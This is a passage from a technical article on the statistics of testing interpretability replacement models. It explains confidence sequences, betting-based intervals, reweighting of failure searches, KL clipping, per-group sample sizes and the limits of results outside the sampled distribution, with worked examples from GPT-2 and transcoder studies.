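An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If the researcher instead checks the result after every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good, each check adds a chance of being misled. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, not 5%.

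A confidence sequence allows for this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% error among the sample sizes. The interval after $n$ prompts gets

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these amounts add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. Using $\delta_n$ in Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 0.35 after 50 prompts, instead of 0.19. Reaching 0.03 takes about 12,800 prompts instead of 2,050.

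A second version needs far fewer prompts when the scores vary little. It tests each candidate value $m$ for the true average with an imaginary series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and each score $Y$ multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out any $m$ for which the money reaches 20 units.

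For example, when $m = 0.9$ and the bet is one half, the largest that Asiaee allows, each perfect score multiplies the money by 1.05. So 62 perfect scores in a row multiply it by about 20.6, which rules out 0.9. Hoeffding's version needs several hundred perfect scores to rule it out. In the digit experiment, betting certified the best substitute at 0.90 after 64 tests, while Hoeffding's version took 1,141.

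Asiaee's second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Each test ran the model on an altered sentence, restored the original activations of 3 to 13 attention heads, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. All five groups of heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of it on average. After 2,000 tests, the interval's half-width was about 7 percentage points with the Hoeffding method and 0.5 with the betting method.

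A narrow interval doesn't make the score a better measure of mechanism. The score treats any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it can't distinguish a group of heads that restores the normal behaviour from one that overshoots. Asiaee says the method certifies only the chosen score and doesn't show that the score captures the right causal structure.

### Searching for failures without distorting the average

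After a few failures, a researcher may want to try more interventions like the ones that caused them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the plain average of the results will then make the replacement model look worse than it is over the stated distribution. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the actual sampling.

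Suppose 98% of the stated interventions are ablations and 2% are reversals, in which the researcher sets a feature to the negative of its original value. The replacement disagrees with the original after 5% of ablations and 60% of reversals, so the true disagreement rate is $0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 6.1\%$. The researcher draws half of the tests from the stated distribution and makes the other half reversals.

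| Intervention | Stated share | Share in the test | Weight | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 98% | 49% | 2 | 5% |
| Reversal | 2% | 51% | 0.039 | 60% |

The plain average is 33%. Applying the weights returns it to $0.49 \times 2 \times 5\% + 0.51 \times 0.039 \times 60\% \approx 6.1\%$. The researcher can report this average along with a fairly precise result for reversals, which ordinary sampling would rarely have tested.

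Drawing some of the tests from the stated distribution limits the weight any single result can get. If a share $\alpha$ of the tests comes from the search for failures and the rest from the stated distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 when $\alpha = 1/2$.

In Asiaee's tests, a search that learned from earlier failures didn't reduce the number of samples needed to judge a substitute's average. Certifying one substitute at 0.90 took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the search. Showing that another was below 0.70 took a median of 88 with ordinary sampling and 118 with the search. Each median comes from only five runs, but the results suggest using the search to find failures rather than to save computation.

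According to the reporting checklist in the paper's appendix, researchers should state the input distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, and give a confidence sequence instead of a single number. Those who searched for failures should also state $\alpha$ and confirm that they applied the weights. Those who tested many components should correct for this or say that their intervals are optimistic, because the best of 20 results is partly due to luck.

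### Scores without an upper limit

The guarantees require a score with fixed limits, but KL divergence has no upper limit. However many prompts a researcher has tested, one more could have a divergence large enough to greatly change the average. Asiaee therefore clips KL, replacing every value above a chosen maximum with that maximum.

Clipping KL divergence can hide the failures that matter most. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.01 nats and one has 20 nats, the average is 0.21 nats. Clipping each prompt's divergence at 1 nat lowers the average to 0.02 nats. A report of clipped KL should include the clipping threshold and the share of prompts that exceeded it.

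Another option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. It is always between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping. It is also the lowest rate at which the two models' sampled tokens can differ, so it is easier to interpret than a value in nats. But it is less sensitive than KL to tokens that the replacement wrongly gives almost no probability.

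### Separate results for each group

An average over different kinds of input can hide a low score on one of them, so each kind that matters to the claim should have its own result and enough prompts to support it. Mao and colleagues averaged agreement over three memory tasks with 50 prompts each. If a model matched on 148 of the 150 prompts and both mismatches came from one task, its score on that task would be 48 out of 50. The exact 95% interval for that score would be about 86% to 99.5%, much wider than the interval for all 150 prompts.

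Errors can also be grouped by part of the model. In *DifFRACT*, the transcoders for FLUX.1 dev had normalized errors of 0.04 to 0.23 for the image and 0.001 to 0.029 for the text prompt. Even the best image transcoder did worse than the worst text transcoder, which a single average would not have shown.

A claim about several groups needs more prompts per group than a claim about one. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one match rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 prompts. For 95% confidence that the intervals for five groups are all correct, each interval needs 99% confidence. That takes about 1,060 prompts per group, or 5,300 in total. Researchers who can't collect that many prompts could test fewer groups, as long as they choose the groups before seeing the results.

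Comparing two transcoders takes fewer prompts when both are run on the same ones. Suppose one matches the original model on 710 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 690. If they were run on separate sets of prompts, chance could easily explain a difference this small. With the same prompts, there might be 30 on which only the first matches and 10 on which only the second does. Two equally good transcoders would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

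### Inputs outside the sample

These intervals apply only to the collection from which the researcher drew the prompts. Testing 2,050 English web pages instead of 50 gives a more precise result for English web pages but no information about Arabic conversations. If a new use includes kinds of text that the test left out, the only certain limits on the match rate for those kinds are 0% and 100%.

Suppose a replacement model matches the original on 95% of tokens in English web text, and a company wants to study a system in which 20% of the tokens are code. If the 95% rate holds for the other 80% of tokens, the overall rate could be anywhere from $0.8 \times 95\% = 76\%$ to $76\% + 20\% = 96\%$. Testing a few hundred samples of the company's code would narrow this range, but testing more web pages would not.

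The same limit applies to interventions. Reweighting can correct for testing reversals too often, but if a researcher tests only ablations, there are no reversal results to reweight.
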